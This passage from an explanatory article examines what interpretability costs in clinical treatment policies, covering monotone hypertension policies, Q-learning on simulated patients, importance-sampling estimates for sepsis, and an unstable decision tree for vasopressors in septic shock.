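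Another test reversed the order of the health states, so that the policy could never treat a sicker patient more. The price fell slightly, to 18.19. The two opposite rules have almost the same price because the best monotone policy usually prescribes the same treatment for every health condition within a year, which satisfies both rules. The low price therefore shows that, in this model, ignoring the patient's health condition makes the policy only slightly worse, not that doctors are right to treat sicker patients more.

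The ranking of treatments can matter more. When Garcia and colleagues ranked and grouped drugs by their effect on diastolic pressure, the monotone price rose to 71.49, while the class-ordered price was only 19.60. The risk calculator uses only systolic pressure, so ranking by diastolic pressure can force the policy to choose drugs that lower the calculated risk less.

### Intuitive policies and short ones

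Garcia and colleagues state that they use "interpretable" to mean that a policy fits human intuition, in this case that sicker patients need more treatment. They don't use it to mean inherently explainable or transparent. They consulted clinicians but didn't test whether doctors understand or accept the resulting policies.

For one patient, the policy is a table with 60 entries, one for each combination of six conditions and ten years. If the treatment within each year is the same for every condition, ten entries are enough. But each patient has a different table, and a doctor needs a computer to produce it. The guidelines cover all patients with a few rules, but using them loses 3,262 QALYs per 100,000 people.

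The monotone rule also applies only within a patient's table. In the tenth year, the example patient with stage 1 hypertension gets an ARB. The same patient with stage 2 hypertension, if still healthy, gets a beta-blocker, which the study ranks below an ARB. A doctor comparing the two tables might find that as odd as stopping treatment after a stroke.

Class-ordered policies can be harder to predict because the rule does not restrict choices within a class. The class of five-drug treatments contains 91 combinations, and the policy may switch freely among them.

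### How far to trust the simulated gains

No patient has followed these policies. Garcia and colleagues tested each policy in the same model that they used to optimise it, so the comparison favours the optimised policies over the guidelines.

The gain for people with elevated blood pressure comes entirely from treating people whom the guidelines leave untreated, so it depends heavily on the assumed burden of taking a pill. In the model, someone who takes one drug for all ten years loses about 0.02 QALYs to side effects, and the average net gain in this group is 0.056. If the burden were about four times as large, a person with that average gain would no longer benefit from the drug. The sensitivity analyses don't vary the assumed burden.

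The monotone policy's measured loss compared with the optimal policy also depends on the model. If the model underestimates how much drugs help after a stroke, the optimal policy's odd behaviour is a mistake, and the monotone policy might do better with real patients.

Garcia and colleagues also mention that race- and sex-related errors in the risk calculator could carry over to the recommended treatments. In the preprint, they add that some researchers object to QALYs for putting a number on what people are "worth".

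### Learning monotone policies from simulated patients

The mixed-integer program needs exact transition probabilities, but the method in Marrero and Yi's *Model-Based Q-Learning with Monotone Policies for Personalized Management of Hypertension* (2024) needs only a simulator. This version of Q-learning simulates 100,000 ten-year histories for each patient. In each health state, it tries only treatments at least as strong as those it last used in healthier states and no stronger than those it last used in sicker states. A small integer program then picks the monotone policy with the highest total of estimated returns.

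Marrero and Yi tested the method on four example patients, with 21 treatments that differ only in the number of drugs at half and full dose. The learned policies did better than the guidelines and came within 0.007 QALYs of the optimum, or about two and a half days in full health. Marrero and Yi consider this loss negligible in practice. It is about 45 times the average loss that Garcia and colleagues found from requiring a monotone policy, although the two studies use different models and patients.

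Marrero and Yi also claim to prove that the learned policy approaches the best monotone policy as the number of simulated histories grows. But the final step gives every health state the same weight, no matter how few patients reach it. In the three-state example with 98% stroke patients, that step would produce a policy that gives drug B to everyone, although treating nobody is better.

The estimated returns also assume that the patient will get the best unrestricted treatment in later years, which a monotone policy may not allow. Grand-Clément and colleagues warn about the same problem with decision trees. Today's decision is optimal only if the later ones are too, so fitting a tree to it makes little sense if trees will also replace those later decisions.

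### Estimating a policy's value from past records

Garcia and colleagues could calculate how much value is lost by requiring a readable policy because they could compute the value of any policy from their model. Researchers in intensive care often have only records of what doctors did and how patients fared. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021) used 11,739 such records to recommend treatments for dangerously low blood pressure. It grouped the moments when doctors make decisions into 33 clusters, few enough for specialists to inspect. The recommended policies had higher estimated rewards than the doctors' actual decisions, but such estimates can be very unreliable.

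A common way to estimate a new policy's value is importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the policy would have done. If π(a | s) is the probability that the new policy chooses treatment a in state s, and μ(a | s) is the same probability for the doctors, a patient's record has the weight

w = product over all decisions of π(a | s) / μ(a | s).

Suppose a policy makes six decisions per patient, and each time there is a 50% chance that a doctor chose the same treatment. Only about 1 record in 64 then matches the policy on all six decisions. Each matching record gets a weight of 64, and the rest get a weight of zero. If the chance of agreement is 20%, only 1 record in 15,625 matches.

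*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) shows how this affects estimates for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study used records of 11,482 patients, with decisions about fluids and blood-pressure-raising drugs every four hours for up to a day. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 otherwise.

Their own policy comes from decision trees that predict what doctors do. It groups similar patients and recommends the most common treatment in each group. This table compares its estimated value with those of other policies. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give an equally precise estimate:

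| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual decisions | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 74.1 | 64.1 |
| One of the three most common treatments | 75.1 | 628.9 |
| Neural network trained with BCQ | 83.0 | 19.3 |
| Neural network trained with DQN | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 1.6 |

The estimate in the last row is based on the equivalent of fewer than two patients. Taken literally, it means that 99% of patients would survive if doctors chose treatments at random, compared with 86% now.

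For the same reason, the 15.2 points by which the DQN network's value exceeds the tree policy's are not a meaningful measure of the price of interpretability. Measuring it requires reliable values for both the best unrestricted policy and the readable one. Even the tree policy's advantage over doctors is uncertain, because its estimates varied widely between random splits of the data.

The evidence is better for rheumatoid arthritis. Matsson and colleagues studied 1,565 patients, and the most-common-treatment policy had an effective sample size of 406. Its estimated advantage was large compared with the variation between splits.

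These estimates are more reliable because the policy stays close to what doctors already do, not because it is readable. A readable policy that departed from what doctors do would be as hard to evaluate as a neural network. Staying close also limits how much a policy can improve on current practice. But readable trees help researchers check another assumption, that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and its outcome. If doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look worse in ways nobody recorded, the drug will seem less effective than it is.

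Comparing policies is even harder if researchers trained them for different goals. Standard methods estimate value under one fixed reward, so *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) instead checks whether patients did better when their treatment was closer to each policy. That allows comparisons across rewards, but doctors may depart from a policy because a patient is unusually ill.

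### A three-test tree for septic shock

Even a very small tree can fit chance patterns in the records. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, studied 2,415 patients who were already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first drug for raising blood pressure in septic shock. Doctors can continue with norepinephrine alone or add vasopressin or epinephrine. This is a single decision rather than a sequence, which makes evaluation easier. The tree they fitted was:

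- If the highest recent dose was at most 0.16 micrograms per kilogram per minute, add epinephrine for patients over 60, and otherwise add nothing.
- If the dose was higher, add vasopressin if mean arterial pressure is at most 57, and otherwise add epinephrine.

On the data used to build the tree, estimated mortality was 27.9% under its policy, compared with 47.3% under the doctors' decisions. When Zhang and colleagues used separate data for fitting and testing, the tree's estimate rose to 37.9%. Always adding epinephrine gave a slightly lower estimate of 37.0%, so the tree's three tests brought no measurable benefit.

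The tree was also unstable. Among trees refitted to random resamples of the patients, the most common variable for the first test was used in that position only about 20% of the time. In a second database, the apparent overall benefit of epinephrine disappeared, although with 568 patients that estimate was very imprecise.

Zhang and colleagues advise against using the tree at the bedside, partly because of a recommendation they found by reading it. The tree recommends epinephrine for older patients on low doses, but other research links epinephrine to more heart attacks than similar drugs, and many of the older patients who received it already had heart disease.
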